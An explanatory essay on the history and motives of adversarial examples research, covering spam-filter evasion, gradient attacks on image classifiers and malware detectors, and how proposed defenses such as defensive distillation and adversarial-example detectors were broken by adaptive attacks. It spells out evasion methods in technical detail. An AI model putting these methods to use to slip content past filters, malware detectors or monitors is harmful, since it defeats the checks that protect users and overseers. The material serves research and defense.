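# Adversarial examples research: how far security, rather than safety, drove its growth

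## What adversarial examples are, and what it means to say that security drove the research

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed or altered to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake. In the best-known cases, a researcher changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a model that had labeled it correctly now labels it wrongly, often with high confidence. Researchers have since done the same with sound recordings, text, video and computer programs. Two papers from 2013 started the modern research, and the literature is now very large. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counted more than 11,354 papers posted between 2021 and July 2024 on attacks against machine learning, a field in which adversarial examples are one major branch.

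Whether security made adversarial examples research grow depends on what counts as a security reason for doing the work and on what "made it grow" means. Security is a natural explanation because the field's vocabulary (attack, defense, adversary, threat model) comes from computer security.

### A cat labeled guacamole

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. Google's Inception v3, for instance, takes a square photograph and returns a probability for each of 1,000 labels. In *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the research group labsix altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that Inception v3 labeled it guacamole, though the two pictures look the same to a person. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the classifier's confidence as 88 percent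 for "tabby cat" on the original and 99 percent for "guacamole" on the altered copy.

The method borrows from the way engineers train a network. As Carlini puts it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Training adjusts the network's many internal values, called parameters. The software computes a loss, a number that is near zero when the network gives the right label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. It also computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether slightly raising each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. An attacker uses the same procedure but keeps the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the pixels instead.

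Anish Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, works through the cat in code. The attacker picks a target label, here guacamole for no particular reason, takes a copy x′ of the original image x, and repeats two steps:

1. x′ ← x′ + α · ∇ log P(guacamole | x′)
2. x′ ← clip(x′, x − ε, x + ε)

The first step moves every pixel value by a small amount, set by α, in the direction that makes "guacamole" more probable. The second pulls back any value that has moved more than ε (epsilon) from where it began. Athalye set epsilon at 2/255. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no value could move by more than two units on that scale. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability of guacamole. It fell from 4.19 at round 10 (a probability of about 1.5 percent) to 0.58 at round 20 (56 percent) and 0.009 at round 100 (99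 percent).

The altered picture no longer fooled the classifier when Athalye rotated it by 22.5 degrees, and labsix also found that a slight rotation brought back the label "tabby cat". To fix this, Athalye averaged the loss over ten random rotations in every round, raised epsilon to 8/255, and ran 300 rounds instead of 100. The classifier labels the resulting picture of a cat "guacamole" even when it is rotated.

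### Perturbations, attackers and scores

The change from x to x′ is the perturbation, and epsilon is its maximum permitted size, which can be measured in different ways. The l-infinity limit, which Athalye used, caps the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The l2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank perturbations in opposite orders. The cat image consists of 268,203 numbers (299 by 299 pixels in three colors), each between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by 2/255 gives an l-infinity size of 0.008 and an l2 size of about 4.1. Turning one black pixel white gives an l-infinity size of 1, the largest possible, but an l2 size of only 1.7.

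Neither measure matches how people see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change by any measure of this family. Their definition of "adversarial example" requires no perturbation, so it also covers an advertisement that a spammer draws from scratch to get past a filter.

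A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Athalye's attacker wants one particular wrong label (a targeted attack; in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do), knows everything about the network, and may change each color value by up to 2/255. Full knowledge of the model makes this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model inputs and see its outputs, or else builds a substitute model and tries attacks developed on it against the original, which often works. Security researchers had an older name, evasion attack, for altering an input at test time to escape a classifier. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that every defense should come with a threat model, even if its designers have no interest in security, because a claim of robustness without one is usually either impossible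 to refute or trivially false.

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The score can depend heavily on which attack is used. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested a defense called PixelDefend on small color photographs, with an l-infinity limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Its robust accuracy was 75 percent under the original kind of evaluation and below 10 percent under their stronger attack, with the same limit. A stronger attack may succeed where another failed, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

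### Three reasons to study them

The security motive is that people may attack deployed systems. An attacker gains when a malware detector passes a malicious file, or when an ad blocker mistakes an advertisement for ordinary content. The threat model should therefore describe a realistic attacker, including what they want, what they can alter, and whether they have an easier way to get what they want. The cat example doesn't meet this standard, as Carlini acknowledges: "This is not a real threat."

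The safety motive is that advanced AI may fail badly in rare or worst-case conditions, with or without an attacker. Here the adversary is a testing instrument. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic for a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of turning up a single failure. Someone who searches for the failure may find it quickly, and if a capable and determined searcher cannot, then chance is unlikely to either. Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, put the same thought in terms of what training minimizes. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over typical inputs, and a model with a very low average can still be arbitrarily bad on some particular input, which matters where "even a single catastrophic failure is not acceptable". One would like to bound the largest loss on any input that could occur, but nobody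 can search all of them. So they substitute the adversarial risk,

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], where x′ ranges over the inputs within ε of x,

that is, the average over ordinary inputs x, with correct labels y, of the worst loss L that the model f incurs anywhere nearby. The substitution has a cost. Adversarial risk is only a lower bound on the true worst case, and a model that is safe in the neighborhood of every test image may still fail on something unlike any of them.

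A second safety argument concerns AI systems that optimize. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of which safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability, describes future agents guided by neural networks that stand in for human values. An agent that searches for whatever such a network scores highly is doing roughly what Athalye's code did when it altered a cat photo until a classifier labeled it guacamole. The agent could end up with something that scores highly but that people don't value, even though no one intended harm. *Safetywashing* also describes an opposing argument, that robustness is a by-product of better general capabilities and will arrive with scale. It treats neither argument as much help in deciding whether robustness work is useful for safety. In its own measurements, some robustness benchmarks mostly tracked general capability, while others seemed to measure something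 separate. Safety is therefore a real motive for this research, whatever the merits of the argument.

Scientific curiosity is a reason to study adversarial examples even without an attacker or a catastrophe in mind. A network can classify ordinary photographs better than people do, yet do no better than random guessing after a change no person would notice. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that humans and machines reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways, and treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. Another scientific question is why an example made for one model so often fools another. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, conclude from this both that an attacker does not need precise knowledge of the target and that different learning algorithms seem to draw similar boundaries between classes.

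Papers often mix these motives, but the motive affects which assumptions are reasonable. A team protecting a spam filter may reasonably assume that spammers cannot see inside it, while a team estimating the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system has no reason to make that assumption. Gilmer and colleagues complain that much of the literature on defenses cites security as a motive but uses rules that fit no attacker they could identify. They ask authors to present either a realistic threat or a different reason for the work.

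### One paper, three reasons

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), computer scientists at Stanford, combine different motives in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. They introduce adversarial examples as both an intriguing phenomenon and "a serious vulnerability in current ML systems", and ask in the abstract whether the arms race between attackers and defenders can be ended. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could push its test error above 35 percent. The proof appeals to security readers because it covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

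The guarantee covers accidents as well as attacks, because a bound on every permitted change holds whether a malicious person or a faulty sensor made the change. The paper compares its result to efforts to verify air traffic control systems and self-driving cars, and adds that critical infrastructure will probably need guarantees of this sort. It also reports a finding about networks themselves. Its method gave much tighter bounds for a network trained with the bound in mind than for networks trained in other ways, where the bounds were nearly useless, even for one network that seemed to resist attack. The paper concludes that engineers may be able to train networks that are amenable to proof, much as programmers can write software that is. A reader sorting papers by motive could reasonably put this one under any of the three headings.

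### Four meanings of "driven by"

NIST attributes the growth of research on attacks against machine learning to the discovery of evasion attacks. This is plausible, but it barely helps assign credit, because it doesn't show who made the later discoveries or why thousands of others followed.

"Security drove the research" can mean that security researchers made the main discoveries. One can check this against author lists and careers, but it doesn't establish why those researchers did the work. Carlini, for example, begins a talk to AI alignment researchers with "I'm a computer security person" and later explains that the adversarial perspective is valuable for estimating the true worst case, which is the safety argument almost word for word.

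The claim can also be about the motives that researchers state in their papers. The evidence is plentiful, because most papers open by explaining why their subject matters, but it is weak. A sentence about hostile attackers is easy to write and easy for a reviewer to accept. Serban and colleagues observe that many publications contain claims of security consequences, and that critics find some of them exaggerated. Researchers may also leave out motives that reviewers would find odd, which in 2015 might have included worry about far more advanced AI.

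A third meaning concerns who funded the research, and a paper's acknowledgments can suggest a different motive from its introduction. Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang extended their method to deeper networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. The text is about attack models and "securing" networks. The acknowledgments thank the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, two organizations that fund work on risks from advanced AI, along with the Hertz Foundation and the US National Science Foundation for Steinhardt's fellowships. The paper would count as security research by its stated motive, but at least partly as safety research by its funding. Researchers may not share their funders' purposes, however, and a general science fellowship reveals little about any motive.

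In the last, causal meaning, a group such as the security researchers, the safety funders or the military programs drove the research if the field would have grown much less without it. A group's counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that group. A group can do excellent, much-cited work and still get little of this credit if others were about to do or fund the same work. For example, Raghunathan and colleagues, who wrote the first certified-defense paper, report that Zico Kolter and Eric Wong developed a comparable method independently and in parallel, in a paper that appeared shortly after the first version of theirs. If Raghunathan's group at Stanford had worked on something else, the idea of training a network together with its proof would very likely have appeared at about the same time.

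These four questions may have different answers. For example, security researchers could have made the decisive discoveries even if the field would have grown almost as fast without them. Safety funders could have paid for only a small share of the papers, including some that no one else would have supported.

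## The discoveries of 2013 and 2014, and the spam-filter research before them

In 2013 two groups, working separately and a few months apart, found that an attacker can fool a neural network by following a gradient. One group was testing malware detectors, and the other was trying to work out what deep networks learn. The malware group could draw on almost ten years of research into spam filters, which real spammers had begun attacking on their own.

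### Spammers and spam filters

By the early 2000s, email filters were learning from examples which words tend to appear in spam, and spammers were misspelling those words and padding their messages with innocent ones. In the keynote talk *Wild Patterns*, the security researcher Battista Biggio (2025) gives the example of a linear filter, which assigns each word a fixed weight, positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and rejects it if the total is above zero. A stock tip opens with "Start 2007 with a bang!" The word "start" has a weight of +2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have +1 each, so the score is +6 and the filter rejects the message. The spammer then writes "st4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter doesn't recognize, and the score falls to +3. Adding "campus", with a weight of −4,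 lowers it to −1. The filter now accepts the message, and a person can still read the advertisement.

According to Biggio and Roli's survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), the first systematic study of this contest was *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington. It describes spam filtering as a game in which the spammer loses points for each change to a message and gains points for each spam that gets through. The spammer looks for the changes that bring a message's spam score below the filter's threshold while losing the fewest points. In the simplest version, an added word loses 1 point and a delivered message gains 20, so the spammer will add up to 20 words. The researchers tested this version on a collection with 481 spam messages, using a common type of filter called naive Bayes. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original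 form and all 481 after the spammer had added words.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates the spammer by estimating how likely it is that each innocent-looking message began as spam and was disguised with the least possible effort. This filter missed only 93 spam messages, but the test favored it because its designers knew exactly what strategy the spammer used and how much effort each change took. When they let the two sides keep responding to each other, neither reached a stable strategy. The words that spammers added became common in spam and stopped making messages look innocent, so spammers dropped them until they became a sign of innocent messages again.

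This game also assumes that the spammer knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked what a spammer could do just by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones the filter blocked, which is now called a black-box attack. Their attacker starts with one spam message and one legitimate message, and changes one into the other a word at a time until the filter's verdict flips, which identifies a word that matters. The attacker then takes a version that the filter accepts and works back toward the original spam, undoing changes or replacing two changes with one, and keeps every version that still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that, for a linear filter, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get through.

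Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled by hand. An attacker who knew only the 1,000 most common English words in those messages had to change a median of 34 words to get past the naive Bayes filter and 12 to get past the other. The attack took a median of about 25,000 test messages against the first filter and 10,000 against the second. These medians exclude failed runs. Across all the word lists they tried, the attack never got started in 16 percent of runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that solving spammers' problems for them might seem counterproductive, but argued that weaknesses have to be found before anyone can fix them.

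In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to classify every kind of attack on a learning system. Their main example was a program that watches network traffic for intruders. They sorted attacks into eight classes using three questions: whether the attacker can tamper with the training data, whether the aim is to get something harmful accepted or to cause errors that make the system unusable, and whether the attacker is interested in one particular input or any input. Other security researchers used the term evasion for attacks that leave training alone and get something harmful accepted. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues call an attacker who does this "the shifty spammer". They also advise researchers who are unsure what an attacker can do to overestimate the attacker,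 as is usual in computer security. Researchers who later studied white-box attacks followed that advice.

All of this research had a security motive, but not all of the researchers were security specialists. Dalvi and colleagues presented their paper at a data-mining conference, as did Lowd and Meek. In 2005, counting security-motivated papers would therefore already have given a different total from counting papers by security researchers.

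### A malware detector that seemed safe

According to Biggio and Roli, researchers knew before 2010 that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and some had proposed simple remedies, such as spreading the weight more evenly over many words so that a spammer would have to change more of them. Nonlinear classifiers looked like a better defense because the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so an attacker can't choose what to change just by looking at a list of weights.

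In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, of the University of Tübingen, seemed to confirm this. They built a detector for malicious PDF files using a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that can be linear or nonlinear, and then attacked it themselves. Their nonlinear version scored a file by its similarity to files in the training data. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025 percent of malicious files past it. Biggio notes that the same attack succeeded 50 percent of the time against a linear version. Šrndić and Laskov wrote that they had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the detector's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

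Biggio and Roli describe reading about Šrndić and Laskov's result and asking what would happen if someone designed an attack for the nonlinear detector. Šrndić and Laskov's attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence of how the detector would fare against a stronger attack. Anyone with the model can calculate the gradient of an SVM's or a neural network's score and follow it downward, so an attacker did not need to invert anything.

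Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that they presented at a machine learning conference in September 2013 and posted online four years later, turned this into an algorithm. Šrndić and Laskov were among the coauthors, as was Blaine Nelson from the Berkeley group. If g(x) is the detector's score for a file with features x, and a positive score means "malicious", the attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and solves

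minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the file has changed and d_max is the most the attacker can change it. The algorithm has the same structure as Athalye's cat-to-guacamole code, with small gradient steps and a correction whenever the total change exceeds the limit. The attacker tries to make the score as low as possible, because a defender could catch a file that had barely crossed the line by moving the line slightly.

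An attacker who follows the gradient of g can get stuck in a region unlike any real file, where the score stays positive or hardly changes. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional second term, which they called mimicry, that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files.

Their first test, which they called a toy example, used handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the classifier labeled it 7. The attack could change the image by 5,000 gray levels in total, out of nearly 200,000 possible across its 784 pixels. The altered image bore only a weak resemblance to a 7 unless the attack used mimicry, in which case it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

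The PDF test was more realistic. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add them. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and set each detector to flag 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones by mistake. Adding five to ten keywords, usually /Linearized repeated, was almost always enough to get past the linear SVM. The nonlinear SVM took more added keywords to evade, but the attack got past it too, and did so more often with mimicry.

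The neural networks, each with a single hidden layer, at first seemed much more robust than either SVM because their scores were almost flat for most malicious files. With a gradient near zero, the attack had no direction to follow and stopped after a few steps. Mimicry gave it a direction, and the attack then succeeded far more often, which showed that the networks had been vulnerable all along. Later researchers found the same false security in many published defenses and called it gradient masking.

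In another version of the test, the attacker knew the detector's type and features but did not have the detector itself. The attacker collected 100 files, obtained the detector's labels for them, and trained a substitute on the labeled files. Files altered to fool the substitute, without mimicry, got past the real detector almost as often as files altered with full knowledge of it. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

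### Photographs of ostriches

Deep learning researchers discovered adversarial examples in a different way. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet had won the main competition in image recognition, and few people could explain how such networks reached their answers. According to Biggio and Roli, a team based mainly at Google and New York University was trying to visualize what these networks had learned by looking for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. The team expected meaningful changes, such as a different background or object shape, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

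Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the result that December and introduced the term "adversarial examples". For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that satisfies two conditions:

minimize ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

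Here f(x) is the label the network gives x, and ‖r‖₂ is the l2 size of the perturbation. Finding an exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the wrong label. They then searched for the weighting that gave the smallest perturbation that still produced the wrong label. The optimizer, L-BFGS, was effective but slow.

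Szegedy and colleagues' method produced an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They published photographs that AlexNet labeled correctly at first, but labeled "ostrich" after their pixel values changed by an average of less than two units on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When they added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51 percent right, but adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero.

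They also found that adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, so the quirks of a single network alone could not explain them. They split 60,000 training digits into halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for one network fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26 percent of the time. They fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.9 percent of the time, against 2.4 percent for random noise of the same size. That effect was small, but when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the two rates rose to 98 and 43 percent, while noise still caused errors less than 3 percent of the time.

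"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively explained adversarial examples as extremely rare "pockets" scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers, so that one almost never turns up by chance although one is always nearby. The paper also calculated limits on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. The limits for the eight layers multiply to almost 800,000, which is far too loose to rule out adversarial examples. However, the paper noted that a network with small limits could not have adversarial examples close to ordinary images, an idea that later work on certified defenses developed.

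### A thousand small changes

The pocket theory did not explain why different networks would have pockets in the same places. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that the networks were too linear.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier like Biggio's spam filter, whose score is the sum of each input value times its weight, written w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes w·x + w·η. Suppose that no input value may change by more than ε. The attacker does best by raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε. With n weights of average size m, this shifts the score by

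w·η = ε · m · n.

For 1,000 weights of average size 0.1 and an epsilon of 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. With 100,000 such weights it would shift by 100, although no single input value would change by more than before. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all 1,000 weights had size 0.1, raising or lowering each input at random would typically shift the score by only about 0.03. The spammer in Biggio's example makes a few large changes to words with useful weights, while an attacker can make a tiny change to every one of a photograph's many pixels.

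Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. They therefore treated the network's loss J as if it were linear around a given image x with correct label y. The best perturbation is then

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's parameters. Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation, where L-BFGS needs a long search, and later attacks repeat the step many times.

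With an epsilon of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. A change of that size is visible, but the digits remain legible because they are almost entirely black and white. On small color photographs, the error rate was 87 percent with an epsilon of 0.1. Combining twelve networks barely helped, since the error rate was still 91.1 percent when the attack targeted all twelve together. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, the digits the malware group had used, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent.

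The linear account also offered a reason for transfer. Networks trained on the same task might all resemble the same linear classifier, and so share its weaknesses. To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial examples made for a deep network to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for a classifier that responds only to inputs close to stored points. That kind of classifier is strongly nonlinear, and it had very low confidence when it was fooled. Šrndić and Laskov had been wrong to trust their own nonlinear detector, but within two years the idea that nonlinearity might help had reappeared in a different literature.

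The fast gradient sign method has held up better than the linear theory behind it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a way to find exactly where, along a straight line between two inputs, a network switches from one linear function to another. The linear theory predicts that an image and its adversarial version should usually fall within the same linear piece, but they did not, and the network switched more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The attack only requires the loss to keep rising along the chosen direction, which can happen without strict linearity, so its success was weaker evidence for the theory than it seemed in 2014. The pocket theory has also held up poorly. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adversarial examples fill whole regions instead of sitting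 at isolated points. It also describes a later explanation, that networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can disrupt.

### What each group said it was looking for

Biggio and colleagues state a security motive from the first sentence of their malware paper. They wanted designers of spam filters and malware detectors to find weaknesses before attackers did, and they ended by questioning whether anyone should rely on such classifiers in security-sensitive applications. In their acknowledgments, they thank the regional government of Sardinia for most of the funding and Germany's Humboldt Foundation for further support.

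Neither of the two deep learning papers describes an attacker with a goal or cites the research on spam or malware. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example", which sounds like security jargon, in a paper with no security content. They present adversarial examples as the second of two "counter-intuitive properties" of neural networks, after one concerning whether single units inside a network have a meaning of their own. The practical use they suggest is to train networks on adversarial examples to reduce mistakes on ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues also report an improvement in ordinary accuracy, and they interpret the failures as a sign that good test results do not show that "our models truly understand the tasks we have asked them to perform". They mention an "adversary" when discussing training, but only to describe a worst-case calculation.

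Long-term AI safety appears in none of the three papers. Some of the researchers may have cared about it privately, but judging by the written evidence, the discoveries of 2013 and 2014 came from both security work and scientific curiosity.

### Who was first

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field began in 2014. They say the first adversarial examples were the altered spam messages of 2004, and that researchers on deep networks later rediscovered much of what was already in the security literature, including attacks through substitute models. In the 2025 talk, Biggio describes the finding by Szegedy's team as "independently re-discovered". The dates support this, since the malware paper came out about three months earlier. That paper included gradient attacks on neural networks, an altered image and a successful attack through a substitute model. Carlini (2018) lists the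 malware paper first in a reading list for newcomers.

Other researchers have treated the deep learning result as a discovery in its own right. Goodfellow and colleagues credit it to Szegedy's team alone, and Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of papers implicitly do the same. There is a good case for this view. Everyone expected spammers to get past spam filters, but hardly anyone expected the world's best image classifier to mistake a photograph for an ostrich after an invisible change. The malware group's neural networks were small and read about 100 keyword counts. Its substitutes were always of the same type as the target, while Szegedy's team showed transfer between networks of different shapes trained on separate data. Biggio and Roli later described the altered digits as the first such examples against nonlinear algorithms, but according to the 2013 paper, the digit classifier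 was a linear SVM, a type researchers already knew to be vulnerable.

David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, took a position in between. In the abstract of a keynote at a workshop on deep learning and security, Evans (2018) wrote that the research area was new and immature in many ways, but that information security had faced the general problem "for thousands of years".

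The malware group has the stronger claim to the technique, and Szegedy's team to the surprising fact about deep networks, which attracted other researchers. Biggio and Roli themselves date the "considerable attention" to 2014 and credit the papers on deep networks for it. Those papers also gave the new field its usual rule that a perturbation should be as small as possible. This suited Szegedy's team, who were measuring how sensitive a network is, but Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker would rather use every change available to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Much of the later research on defenses combined the small perturbations of the deep learning papers with a stated concern about attackers, a mismatch that Gilmer and colleagues criticized in 2018.

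## Security researchers and the cycle of proposed and broken defenses

From about 2015, much of the research on adversarial examples followed a cycle. A team published a defense and reported that the known attacks mostly failed against it. Someone else then worked out why they had failed and designed what researchers now call an adaptive attack, one made for that particular defense. If the new attack worked, it could be published too, and the next team cited both papers and proposed another defense. The literature could therefore grow even if no model became harder to fool.

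*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later researchers showed to be ineffective. Broken defenses became so common that breaking one no longer qualified as a research contribution, and researchers began to publish papers that broke eight, ten or thirteen at once.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early and popular defense. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) to protect systems from attackers who might crash driverless cars, slip illegal material past content filters or fool biometric locks. Most of them worked at Penn State and the University of Wisconsin, and one at the US Army Research Laboratory. They reasoned that attackers follow gradients, so a network with smaller gradients should be harder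 to attack.

A classifier first computes a score for each label, called a logit, and then turns the logits Z into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of label i = exp(Z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(Z_j / T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it spreads the probabilities more evenly. Engineers already used distillation to compress large networks. They trained a small network on the large one's probabilities instead of on plain labels, so that it could learn, for example, that a certain 7 looks a little like a 1. Papernot and colleagues made both networks the same size. They trained the first at a high temperature, trained the second on its probabilities at the same temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 when the second network went into use. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89 percent to 0.45 percent on handwritten digits and from 87.89 percent to 5.11 percent on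 small color photographs.

In July 2016, two security researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that defensive distillation's protection came from numerical rounding. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained at temperature 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, because they are divided by the temperature. At temperature 1, the logits stay that large. Suppose the right label's logit would normally exceed a rival's by 5. The rival's probability would then be exp(−5), or 0.7 percent, of the right label's. If the lead is 500 instead, the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack can't use it to decide how to change the input. The malware group had met the same problem in 2013 with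 its almost flat neural networks.

Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the logits by 100 again before computing the gradient, a step that doesn't change which label the network picks. With this and two smaller changes to Papernot's attack, they got the label they wanted on 96.4 percent of digits by changing an average of 4.7 percent of the pixels. The modified attack succeeded 86 percent of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had given no protection against it. They advised finding out why an attack fails, since the cause may be superficial.

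### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A month later Carlini and Wagner published a stronger, general-purpose attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Like the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues, it looks for the smallest perturbation δ that gives an image x a chosen wrong label t, by minimizing a weighted sum. In the l2 version, the attacker solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1,

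where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)_i : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)_t , −κ ).

The difference inside f is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target label's logit, so it turns from positive to negative when the model starts to predict the target. The constant κ sets how far the attacker wants the target's logit to exceed the others. With κ = 0, the image barely crosses into the wrong class, and a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. Because f uses the logits, it still has a useful gradient when the probabilities have rounded to 0 and 1.

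The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and changing the label. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The attack finds a good value with 20 rounds of binary search, each taking up to 10,000 gradient steps. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, it writes the pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w.

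Carlini and Wagner chose f, the term that rewards misclassification, after testing seven candidates. The worst produced perturbations about three times as large, on average, as the best. It was the ordinary training loss, which earlier researchers had recommended most often. Its gradient is tiny near the original image, so the search doesn't move unless c, the weight on f, is enormous. Close to the wrong class, the gradient is hundreds of thousands of times larger, so with the same c, f overwhelms the penalty on perturbation size and the search takes steps that are too large.

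The attack succeeded on every image in tests on handwritten digits, small color photographs and the large photographs that Inception v3 classifies. Two of its three versions needed perturbations only a half to a tenth as large as those from the best earlier attacks. Changing only the lowest-order bit of each color value, which is one unit on the 0-to-255 scale, could make Inception v3 give any label. The attack also succeeded every time on distilled networks, although distillation raised the average l2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on small color photographs.

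An attacker didn't need access to the distilled network, because with a large κ, adversarial examples made for an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner proposed that every new defense should have to withstand such examples. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by 100. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that distillation can be seen as a form of gradient masking, but gives it a separate entry because it was so popular.

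### Ten ways to detect an attack

Since no one could make networks label adversarial examples correctly, several teams tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, using three threat models from the malware paper by Biggio and colleagues. In the first, the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. In the second, the attacker knows everything about it. In the third, the attacker knows how the designers trained the detector but has no access to the trained version.

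Two of the detectors were networks trained to recognize adversarial examples. They caught about 98 percent of altered digits when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector as a single network. They succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. A third detector was based on the assumption that adversarial images produce unusual values in the network's inner layers. On color photographs, 80 percent of the adversarial images produced more typical values than the originals did.

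The best detector switched off random parts of the network, repeated this many times, and rejected an image if the answers disagreed. It caught 95 percent of altered color photographs when the attacker did not know about it, and it still caught 60 percent of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. A team that stopped there might have reported that the defense partly worked. Carlini and Wagner traced their attack's failure to their choice of loss. When they averaged the loss over several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. The perturbations on color photographs had to be five times larger than before but were still invisible. This was the only one of the ten detectors that they did not consider completely broken.

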